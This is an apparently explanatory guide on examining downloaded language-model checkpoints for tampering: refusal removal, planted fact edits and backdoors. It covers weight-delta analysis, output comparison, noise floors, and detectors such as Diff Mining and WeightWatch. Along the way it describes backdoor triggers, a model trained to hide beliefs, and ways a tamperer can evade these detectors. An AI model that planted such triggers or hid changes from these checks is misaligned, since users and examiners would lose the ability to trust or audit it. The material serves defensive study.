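An examiner cannot read intent from the weights. A perfect fit shows which arithmetic produced the change, but the same arithmetic can serve other purposes. In one control experiment, Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The weight measure was 1.0, as for a real refusal removal, yet the model still refused. In another, he trained a model whose refusal had been removed to refuse again. It then refused every test request, compared with 12% without the extra training, and the measure was again 1.0.

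Telling these cases apart requires running the model. Hurtado's second measure is the ratio of two distances, the suspect's to the base's, where each is the distance between harmful and harmless requests along the base's refusal direction. The ratio was about 0 after a real removal and 0.99 after the first control. Using both measures together caught 53 of the 57 uncensored models and flagged 5 of the 37 others. Those 37 included no models with strengthened refusals, so the false alarm rate may be higher in practice.

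Unexpected behaviour doesn't show what the editor intended either. The original Qwen model in Ko's study refused to give 23 of 27 answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the edited one refused none. On a scale from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's, its average score in English on statements about Taiwan and 1989 rose from −0.11 to +0.27. The edited Bolt model's average score moved by at most 0.06 in any language or script. The shift in the Qwen model could come from political editing or be a side effect of removing refusals, and the list of changed tensors fits both explanations.

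Removing refusals can also reduce a model's abilities as a side effect. In Young's 2025 comparison, changes in scores on school mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) erased refusal directions in four reasoning models while the models were running. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original level.

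Whether the uploader disclosed enough depends on the model page and the licence. According to Young's 2026 study, the Apache 2.0 licence requires notices of modification, and Mistral's research licence requires prominent ones. Google's terms for Gemma go further and forbid attempts to circumvent safety filters. A notice of modification can satisfy a licence but still omit details an examiner needs. For example, Young's own model cards name the program Heretic but not Young's altered versions of it, which anyone would need to rebuild some of the models.

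## Comparing outputs

Subtracting the base model's weights from the downloaded model's can show where the model changed. To find out how the change affects the model's answers, the examiner has to run both models on the same prompts and compare the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens. Comparing outputs also helps when the weight differences are hard to interpret, as they are after a full fine-tune.

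### Scoring both models on the same text

If each model writes its own answer, every prediction after the first differing word is based on a different context. The examiner can avoid this with teacher forcing, which means giving both models the same finished text and recording the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. Each model processes the whole text in a single pass, which is three to five times as fast as generating text, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

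Both models need the same tokenizer and chat template, or they will receive different inputs. If the uploader added tokens to the vocabulary, the examiner can drop them from the downloaded model's probabilities and rescale the rest to add up to 1.

The usual measure of the difference at one position is the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p′(v) × ln(p′(v) / p(v))

Here p′ is the suspect's probability for token v, p is the base's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Take an invented prompt about the first man on the moon, with all the other tokens lumped together:

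```
next token     base     suspect    contribution to KL
Armstrong      0.900    0.020      -0.08
Gagarin        0.001    0.950       6.51
all others     0.099    0.030      -0.04
```

The total is 6.4 nats. Swapping the two models in the formula would lower it to 3.5, because the sum would then be weighted by the base's probabilities and "Gagarin" would add almost nothing. An examiner looking for answers that the suspect has gained should therefore put the suspect first.

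Over a large set of texts, the examiner records the mean KL, the maximum KL and the share of positions where the most likely token changed. They also sort the texts by KL and read those at the top, because a mean can't show what the changes are about. The right comparison depends on the claim:

| Claim | Reference for the suspect's outputs | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy or lossless conversion | The base, run under several settings | Anything above the noise floor |
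| Quantized version | The base, quantized in the same way | Differences that honest quantization doesn't produce |
| Merge | A rebuild from the stated recipe | Anything above the noise floor |
| Fine-tune | The base and known honest fine-tunes of it | Large differences on subjects unrelated to the declared training |

### Measuring the noise floor

Identical weights don't always give identical probabilities, because a computer rounds after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If the two small numbers are added first, the total rounds to 1.0078, which is the next number after 1 that bfloat16 can represent. If 1 comes first, each small number is less than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds back to 1 each time.

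The order of addition often depends on how many texts the graphics card processes together. According to *LLM-42* (2026), online services group requests into batches of varying size, and the kernels (the low-level programs that do the arithmetic) split their sums differently depending on that size. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this from variation between runs under identical conditions, one source of which is uncommon in current models. An examiner who runs the base model twice with the same settings may therefore see no difference and wrongly set the noise floor at zero. It is better to vary the batch size, the other texts in the batch, the kernels and, if possible, the hardware.

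Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities varied between repeated runs of four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each configuration 50 times in bfloat16, with batches of 2 to 16 prompts on four kinds of accelerator, and recorded the range of probabilities for each of the ten most likely tokens. About 90% of the ranges were below 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% reached 5 percentage points.

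The first figure often understates the noise because about 90% of these tokens had probabilities below 0.1, and the variation was much larger for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. The logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, varied by similar amounts at every probability level, but the conversion shrinks changes near 0 and 1. Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters showed about the same noise.

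Even the large shifts caused by noise produce little KL divergence. If a token's probability rises from 50% to 55% and the other tokens' probabilities fall to compensate, the KL divergence is about 0.005 nats. The divergence for the Gagarin answer is over 1,000 times as large, so an examiner who has the right prompt can tell a planted answer from noise.

Changes in the top token are less informative. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model assigned probabilities of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" under one configuration, and 46.64% and 46.65% under another. The top token changed, but the KL divergence was only about 0.002 nats. An examiner can exclude such cases by counting a change only where the base model's top token led the second by a clear margin, such as 10 percentage points.

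In generated text, one changed token can alter everything that follows. Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model solve mathematics problems on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. Over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Comparing generated answers word for word would therefore wrongly flag almost any genuine copy.

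An examiner who runs both models can reduce the noise by computing in 32 bits. Yuan and colleagues' program, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each matrix just before using it, which takes 34% less memory than a full 32-bit model. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged. The examiner can also use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication and notes that the results still depend on the type of graphics card.

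Published figures can't replace a measurement on the examiner's own system. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones.

Quantization alone causes larger differences than these. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) using 300 tokens of output. If the suspect model is quantized, the examiner should therefore compare it with the trusted base quantized in the same way. If the settings are unknown, quantizing the base with several plausible settings gives a range for the mean and maximum KL.

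### Testing a service that returns only text

Many online services don't provide probabilities, so the examiner has to compare samples of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of samples could come from the same distribution. The examiner collects several completions of each prompt from both models, then counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. The test statistic is

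(average matches within the base's samples) + (average within the suspect's) − 2 × (average between the two)

The maximum mean discrepancy with a Hamming kernel compares two models' completions by counting the positions where they match. If two completions from the same model match at 12 positions on average but completions from different models match at 10, the statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. For identical models it should be near 0. To get a p-value, the examiner shuffles the completions between the two groups many times and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the original value.

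Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and drew an average of ten completions per snippet from each model, each up to 50 tokens long. With these 250 completions per model and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power (how often it detects a real change) was 77.4% across quantization and watermarking, which puts a hidden statistical mark in the text. Power was much lower when the only change was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32.

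The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps at a low learning rate, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An honest fine-tune can therefore be expected to fail the test, and failure does not show whether somebody added a backdoor. The test is suited to checking a service that claims to run an unmodified model. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights.

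Later results were less encouraging. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the false alarm rate, so the test often did no better than chance. The paper also found large distances between deployments of the same model, apparently because the services used different software. An examiner should therefore first run the test on two deployments known to run the claimed model.

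Karvonen and colleagues describe a newer alternative, the Rank-based Uniformity Test. For each prompt, it takes one completion from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model, then checks where the service's completion ranks among the local ones under the local model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, all ranks are equally likely.

The Token-DiFR method requires the service to share its random seed. A common way to sample a token is to add random numbers to the logits and choose the highest total. With the same seed, the examiner can repeat the draw on a trusted copy, and over 98% of the tokens match. When a token doesn't match, the examiner records how far its total falls below that of the expected token. The average of these gaps is the test score. If the service won't share a seed, the examiner can set the temperature to 0, which removes the random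 numbers.

The threshold comes from a pool of honest deployments. Including more kinds of hardware in the pool reduces false alarms but hides small deviations. When the pool for one Qwen model contained two types of graphics card, a service's temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 became harder to detect.

A significant result can also come from a software fault. Anthropic disclosed a bug that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so its models sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The bug was in the inference service, so hashing the weights would not have found it.

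### Why averages miss a local edit

Suppose an edit shifts the output by 10 nats, but only on one prompt in a million. The edit adds

10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats

to the mean KL. One harmless shift from 50% to 55% in every 500 predictions adds just as much, so the mean can't reveal the edit.

The maximum KL would reveal it, but only if the sample contains an affected prompt. If a share q of prompts is affected, the probability of including at least one among n random prompts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a probability of 95%, this gives

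n ≈ ln(20) / q ≈ 3 / q

or about 3 million prompts for one in a million. For one in a thousand, 3,000 would be enough.

Running three million prompts may be feasible. At 50 tokens each, they contain 150 million tokens, which a system that scores 10,000 tokens per second would process in about four hours per model. This is a reasonable test for a claimed exact copy, because a value of 10 nats would be far above the noise, but a hash comparison gives a stronger answer with much less computation. For a fine-tune, honest training can also produce large differences, and the examiner has to recognise the planted one among them.

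A tamperer can also choose a trigger that random prompts almost never contain. If the trigger is three particular words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random three-word sequence has a 1 in 125 trillion chance of matching it. Real text isn't random, but a tamperer can pick words that people don't normally put together.

### Choosing prompts that are likely to show the edit

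An examiner can improve the odds of finding an edit by guessing what someone would want to change. Politicians, companies, medicines and security advice are obvious subjects. With 5,000 subjects and 20 questions about each, the examiner needs 100,000 prompts, a thirtieth of the random sample. The edit should show up if the list includes the edited subject and a suitable question, but otherwise running more of the same prompts won't help.

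The examiner can use the weights to shorten the list of names, as in the search for a ROME edit's subject. A rank-one delta acts most strongly on inputs that lie along its right singular vector v. The examiner can therefore run each name through the base model, record the input x to the changed matrix at the end of the name, and rank the names by the size of v·x. Testing the top 50 with the same 20 questions takes only 1,000 prompts. The same calculation can find the most affected passages in a large collection of ordinary text.

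This works best when a few directions dominate the delta. In a full fine-tune, the strongest directions may come from the legitimate training, so the examiner should use perhaps the top 20 from each matrix and also keep the list of likely subjects.

The search is more sensitive if the examiner knows the planted answer, for example from EditScope, the recovery method of Youssef and colleagues. Given the answer "Glasgow", the examiner can rank prompts by how much the suspect raises its probability. This can reveal a question close to the edited one, where "Glasgow" has risen from 0.01% to 1% but isn't the top answer. The KL divergence on that question is only about 0.04 nats, which the examiner could easily miss in a fine-tune.

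### Reading traces on ordinary text with Diff Mining

The methods so far require a prompt that brings out the changed behaviour. Fine-tuning can also leave traces on unrelated text. For instance, a model trained on documents about baking may give the word "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere. Diff Mining, a method from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, collects such words in three steps:

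1. Run both models on 1,000 passages of web text. At each of the first 30 positions, subtract the base's logit from the fine-tune's for every token in the vocabulary.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists, and read the 100 most frequent.

The models must share a tokenizer, but the examiner needs only their logits.

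This method can find changes that hardly affect the KL divergence. Suppose "cake" has a probability of one in a million at some position, and training raises its logit by 3. The word becomes about 20 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00004 nats. "Cake" can still be among the 100 tokens that rose the most, and if this happens at thousands of positions, it will be near the top of the final list.

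Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (AI models that score answers during training) prefer, and then trained to hide them. The method's list of tokens included "chocolate", which matches a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and "Kotlin", which matches a belief about that programming language. Tokens on the list related to at least a third of the beliefs. Some matches are loose, such as "math" and "Tech", and an examiner who didn't know the beliefs would find it hard to guess the rule behind a word, but they could use a word like "chocolate" to decide which questions to ask the model.

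The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which fit a belief about answers in Spanish. An examiner should therefore run the method on several languages and code, as well as English web pages.

When a fine-tune covers several topics, a single list mixes their tokens. Kocher and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorization, which groups tokens that rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents. Such formatting traces are harmless, but they may help an examiner check whether a published data sample looks like the real training data.

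### Reading activations with the Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) look for the same kind of trace inside the model. Their Activation Difference Lens runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and subtracts the base model's residual stream at the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's. It then averages the differences separately for each of the first five token positions. Averaging tends to cancel differences that depend on the particular text, leaving a constant shift from the fine-tuning.

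To interpret this average vector, the examiner can use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the vector and gives a ranked list of tokens. Another method, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records what the model repeats. The examiner can also add a scaled copy of the vector to the fine-tuned model's residual stream while it answers an unrelated question. When the researchers did this to a model trained on cake recipes, a request for a joke produced text about baking methods.

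An AI agent tried to work out the purpose of the training for each of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Given the lens results and five questions to put to both the fine-tuned model and its base, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the lens results did so in 39% of cases, with 50 questions. Getting the details right was harder, and even the agent with the lens results scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

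Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. When they added an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data, none of the agents reached an average grade above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every tested mixture of on-topic and unrelated text, but at least a third of each mixture was on topic. Someone hiding a backdoor in a large fine-tune could make the backdoor examples a much smaller share of the data, which would probably leave a weaker trace.

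Both methods rely on the hidden change leaving a trace when the model processes unrelated text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that a tamperer can train against this by penalising differences from the base on prompts without the trigger. A ROME edit may also leave little trace, because its formula keeps the effect on common inputs small. None of Minder and colleagues' 33 models came from an editing formula, so their success rate doesn't apply to a single fact planted that way.

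## Telling a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions and slips a few dozen examples with a hidden trigger into the training data. A single training run then produces both changes, and they overlap in the same matrices. The examiner has no formula for the declared change, so they can't subtract it as they would a merge or a refusal removal. The backdoor also may not be the strongest direction in the weight delta, whereas a rank-one edit often is. Before calling such a delta suspicious, the examiner has to know how much ordinary fine-tunes differ from one another.

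### Classifiers trained on labelled models

With enough clean and backdoored models of the same kind, an examiner could train a classifier to tell them apart. TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested this idea in a series of contests. The organisers trained clean and backdoored models for one task, gave research teams a labelled sample, and tested the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results.

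One team computed simple statistics for each tensor, such as the mean, the norm, the stable rank and the singular values, and fed them to an ordinary classifier without running the models. The AUC for telling poisoned models from clean ones varied a lot between rounds:

| Task of the models | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 0.99 and 0.95 |
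| Language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

The classifier was sometimes confidently wrong. In the third malware round, its cross-entropy (a score that penalizes misplaced confidence, so lower is better) was 0.97. Always answering "50%" would have scored 0.69.

It isn't obvious what these classifiers detect. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoned models have larger weights, as they might because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. On image models from TrojAI, the average norm did no better than chance, and a classifier that used the norm of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time. Their own detector subtracts the model from which all the others were fine-tuned, picks the 1,000 individual weights that best distinguish poisoned models from clean ones, and fits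 a linear classifier to them. They report that it works on most of the contest data, but a positive result doesn't give the examiner a trigger or subject to investigate.

Detection worked less well on larger models. Reese and colleagues' explanation is that a small model needs most of its weights for its main task, so a backdoor has to disturb them noticeably, while a large model has spare capacity and can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. They advise caution about this trend, because larger models also produce more statistics to fit from the same number of examples. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) similarly reports that a weight signature that had worked on small image models didn't appear in larger models trained on code. Part of the reason may be that triggers such as a line of dead code take very little change to learn.

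Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available, but that it works much worse on large models. Searching for an input that sets off the backdoor was arguably more successful, especially on bigger models, but took far more computation. They consider the problem unsolved for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search. They also found that models can pick up trigger-like weaknesses by accident, for example by associating cows with grassy backgrounds, so finding a real weakness of this kind doesn't show that anybody planted it.

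An examiner with one suspicious download has no labelled collection of clean and backdoored models on which to train a classifier. They could build that collection by fine-tuning the claimed base a hundred times or more and poisoning half the runs, but the classifier would then learn only from backdoors the examiner designed.

### LoRA adapters

Making such a collection takes less compute with LoRA adapters, which are small and quick to train. Two papers from 2026 tested classifiers on such adapters and got apparently perfect results on small models.

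Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, worked with models of 2 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They take the deltas of the four attention matrices in layer 21 and compute five numbers for each:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them
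- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when there are many extreme values

A logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score. For each family, the researchers calibrated it on 100 poisoned adapters and 400 clean ones trained on eight public datasets. The triggers were the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", which appeared in 1 to 5% of the training examples. The detector correctly classified all 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters in each family.

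The new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, so the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise other kinds. The benchmark's summary lists datasets for the clean adapters but only triggers and poisoning rates for the poisoned ones. If the two groups also differed in their ordinary training data, the classifier could have learned that difference.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares more closely matched adapters. Each one turns Qwen2.5 1.5B into a classifier that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. All were trained on the same 546 examples, but the poisoned ones were also trained on a few hijacking attempts that began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled harmless. With 25 of these added examples, the trigger phrase worked on every test prompt, and accuracy on normal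 prompts stayed at about 95%.

Lelle divides the norm of each matrix's delta by the square root of its number of entries, then takes the standard deviation of the results over all 196 matrices. This standard deviation was higher in each of 30 poisoned adapters than in any of four clean ones, an AUC of 1. By chance, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values only once in about 46,000 tries. But the gap between the highest clean value and the lowest poisoned one was only about 1%, so a fifth clean adapter with slightly different training could have scored higher than a poisoned one.

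When Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC fell to about 0.65. Eleven of the 19 poisoned adapters had lower values than the highest of the four clean ones. Poisoning still changed the number a little, but the random seed changed it much more:

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift due to poisoning | 0.0000046 | 0.0000005 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.0000011 | 0.0000021 |
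| Shift divided by standard deviation | 4.2 | 0.26 |

The larger model was also easier to poison. With 15 poisoned examples, its trigger worked 96% of the time, while the smaller model needed about 23 to pass 90%. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model.

The two papers disagree about which features best detect a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that norms and largest singular values were the weakest features on their own, and that measures of concentration did better. Lelle found the reverse, with concentration measures close to chance. Differences between the backdoors may explain part of this. An adapter that learns to print "HACKED" after a rare string has to add a new response, whereas Lelle's adapters only had to switch between two labels they already used. An examiner who doesn't know the type of backdoor can't tell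 which features to trust.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A classifier needs poisoned examples and returns a yes or no. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs only clean fine-tunes of the same base model. It tries to identify part of the trigger by looking for a vocabulary token that the weight change affects unusually strongly.

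Khilar's test models answered questions about capital cities. The questions often included a wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is Quito", and the models learned to give the right answer anyway. In the poisoned models, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start made the model agree with the guess. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Other examples began with similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", but had correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual openings could mistake one of these phrases for the trigger.

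The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, after each of five neutral openings such as "In the year". For each token k, record the average input xₖ to the matrices in the early layers that read from the residual stream.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect. For each token, compute ‖ΔW xₖ‖, the length of the vector that this difference produces, and average it over the matrices of one attention or MLP part.
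3. Compute the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, to get a mean and a standard deviation for every token.
4. Convert the suspect's score for each token into a number of standard deviations above the clean mean. Take the highest value over the scanned layers and rank the tokens by it.

The examiner never runs the suspect model. The first step takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the examiner can reuse the result for other fine-tunes of the same base model.

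The standardization in the last two steps is essential. Khilar compared the raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78. Much of a raw score therefore reflects the base model, in which some tokens lie along directions that nearly any fine-tuning changes. An invented example shows the effect:

```
token      raw score   clean mean   clean st. dev.   standardized
Paris         3.2          3.0           0.20              1
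table         0.9          0.9           0.10              0
ledger        1.4          1.0           0.05              8
```

"Paris" has the highest raw score, but it scores almost as high in clean models. "Ledger" ranks first after standardization because its score is far outside its usual range. In three cases that Khilar scored both ways, standardized scores identified the trigger every time and raw scores never did.

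Khilar fixed the rule in writing before the main test. The test covered eight poisoned versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium, and in all 14 the top-ranked word was a token from the trigger. An examiner who gets "ledger" still has to find the rest of the phrase and the behaviour it switches on. They can try the word in various prompts, alongside other words likely to be in the phrase, and look for a jump in the KL divergence from the base model.

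To get a yes-or-no answer, the examiner can check whether a model's highest standardized score exceeds the highest score from clean models not used in calibration. When the training recipe differed, this test falsely flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled every model's deltas to the typical size for clean models, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all the poisoned models in that run.

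These samples are small. If the true false alarm rate were 39%, all six clean models would still pass about one time in 20, so the result is only weak evidence against lower rates. The 14 successes are also limited evidence, though less so, because they cover only six trigger phrases, all tied to the same behaviour. The standard deviations can be based on as few as five clean models, which form ten overlapping pairs.

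Khilar also lists several limits. The counted models have fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, and all learned one synthetic task with their embeddings frozen. Nobody has shown that the method works at 7 billion parameters, where Lelle's statistics failed. An attacker who knows how the score works can hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

A high score also doesn't mean that the scanned weights contain the backdoor. When Khilar restored all of those weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but its trigger still ranked first. An examiner should therefore test whether the model responds to a high-scoring word before concluding that the model has a backdoor.

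### Monitoring a model in use with WeightWatch

An operator who has to run a suspect model can wait for the trigger to appear instead of searching for it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) presents WeightWatch, a method that uses the weight delta to choose what to monitor.

For each layer, the program subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's in the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the attention-output matrix and the down-projection. It takes the SVD of each difference and keeps the 20 strongest left singular vectors, which are the directions in which the fine-tune most changed the layer's output. That gives 40 directions per layer. The program skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions.

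While the model processes text, the program computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream at each token and every direction for that layer. It records the lowest and highest values in ordinary conversations, with separate ranges for the user's text and the model's. If any value in a new conversation falls outside its range by more than a small tolerance, the program flags the conversation. The idea is that a trigger pushes the residual stream further along one of these directions than normal text does.

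Ordinary conversations sometimes fall outside a range too. After n conversations, the next one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given range and the same chance of setting a new low. With t ranges, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is about 9% for 2,320 ranges and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because of the tolerance and because one odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

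Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The table separates alarms raised before the model began answering from those raised by the end of its answer.

| Training and trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
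| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one phrase or two together | 100% | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning, one phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan report that WeightWatch flags 93 to 100% of triggered completions across the nine setups, but their table supports this for only eight. They attribute the exception to its trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", both common in the conversations that set the ranges. They repeated the experiment with made-up words such as "BADMAGIC" and describe the result as much better. The share flagged before the answer rose to 53%, but the final share rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

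The full fine-tunes were also unusually easy cases. Half of their 1,252 training examples contained the trigger, compared with about 4% in Lelle's attack with 25 poisoned examples. A backdoor that makes up half the training should dominate the strongest directions of the delta. If it made up 1% of a large fine-tune, the legitimate training might take up all 20 directions in each matrix. The method could still catch the trigger if the trigger pushed the residual stream along one of those directions, but these experiments don't show how often that would happen.

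WeightWatch can't certify a file as free of backdoors, because it only flags behaviour that occurs while it is running. If nobody types the trigger, the program raises no alarm. If the trigger occurs in the conversations used to set the ranges, the program counts it as normal. After an alarm, the program widens the range, so the same trigger may not raise another alarm. The operator should therefore save every flagged conversation.

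The false alarm rates are per conversation, not per model. At a rate of 0.5%, one in 200 ordinary conversations with a given model raises an alarm, so a harmless fine-tune would produce about 50 alarms in 10,000 conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan didn't test whether backdoored models produce a different pattern of alarms from clean fine-tunes on ordinary traffic. An examiner would have to know that to judge the file itself.

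They used the same directions to investigate models before deployment. They ran a million conversations through official chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, collected the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction, and had another language model summarise those conversations. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

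An examiner can read a suspect model's extreme conversations in the same way, but some of the training won't show up in them. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the samples drawn from OLMo's training data, yet none of the model's directions had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this material may not have changed the model's behaviour.

### Which results carry over to another model

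A detector can separate backdoored models from clean ones for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The best control is a clean fine-tune with the same base, data, settings and amount of training as the backdoored model. The examiner also needs a threshold that works on a new model, since they usually can't recalibrate it with poisoned copies of the model they are checking.

| Method | Clean fine-tunes in the comparison | What happened on other models or recipes |
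|---|---|---|
| TrojAI weight classifiers | Made by the same procedure as the poisoned ones | Teams had to do substantial new work for each domain |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapter classifier | 50 per family in the test, matching unclear | A separate classifier for each family |
| Lelle's norm statistic | Four, with the same data and settings but other seeds | The threshold failed at other LoRA ranks, and the statistic failed at 7 billion parameters |
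| Khilar's token score | Same task, with some at another learning rate | The same rule worked on two architectures, with new clean fine-tunes for each |
| WeightWatch | None, only ordinary conversations | New ranges for every model |

In Lelle's results, a threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Within each rank, the statistic still separated poisoned from clean adapters. An examiner can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but then has to train clean adapters at that rank to set a new threshold.

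On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of the norms performed close to chance, but their mean perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence, because a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate two groups of three in one direction or the other one time in ten, so about two of the 19 candidate statistics should do so by chance.

Even a well-matched control doesn't show whether a statistic detects malicious rules or conditional behaviour in general. Lelle's poisoned adapters learned an additional rule that the clean ones didn't, and any additional rule might have raised the norms. To test this, researchers would have to include adapters with harmless rules, such as answering in French whenever a message starts with "FR:". This works like a trigger, but it is a documented feature. The similar phrases with correct answers in Khilar's training data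 are a partial test, although they didn't train the model to do anything unusual.

The threshold that did transfer to other models in Lelle's experiments came from running the models. Lelle put about 40 different phrases in front of hijacking attempts and measured how often each phrase made the adapter call the attempts harmless. The score is the highest rate minus the average rate. A threshold of 0.025, set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, correctly classified all seven adapters tested at 7 billion parameters and all four on Llama 3.2 1B.

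The test works because the backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger. The smaller Qwen adapters reacted to almost any reference to an RFC (an internet standards document), and the Llama adapters reacted to phrases beginning with "per". But the list has to contain something close to the trigger. When Lelle removed all the RFC phrases, the test missed six of the 30 poisoned adapters on the smaller Qwen model. The score failed completely with a trigger about an admin token, which resembled nothing on the list.

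### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a hub screens every upload with a detector that catches 95% of tampered checkpoints and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Nobody knows how many uploads contain a backdoor, so take one in 1,000 as an illustration. For 100,000 checkpoints, the expected results are:

```
               alarm    no alarm      total
tampered          95           5        100
untampered       999      98,901     99,900
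total          1,094      98,906    100,000
```

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. An alarm still raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to 9%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.005%. But a hub that removed every flagged model would remove more than ten harmless models for each backdoored one.

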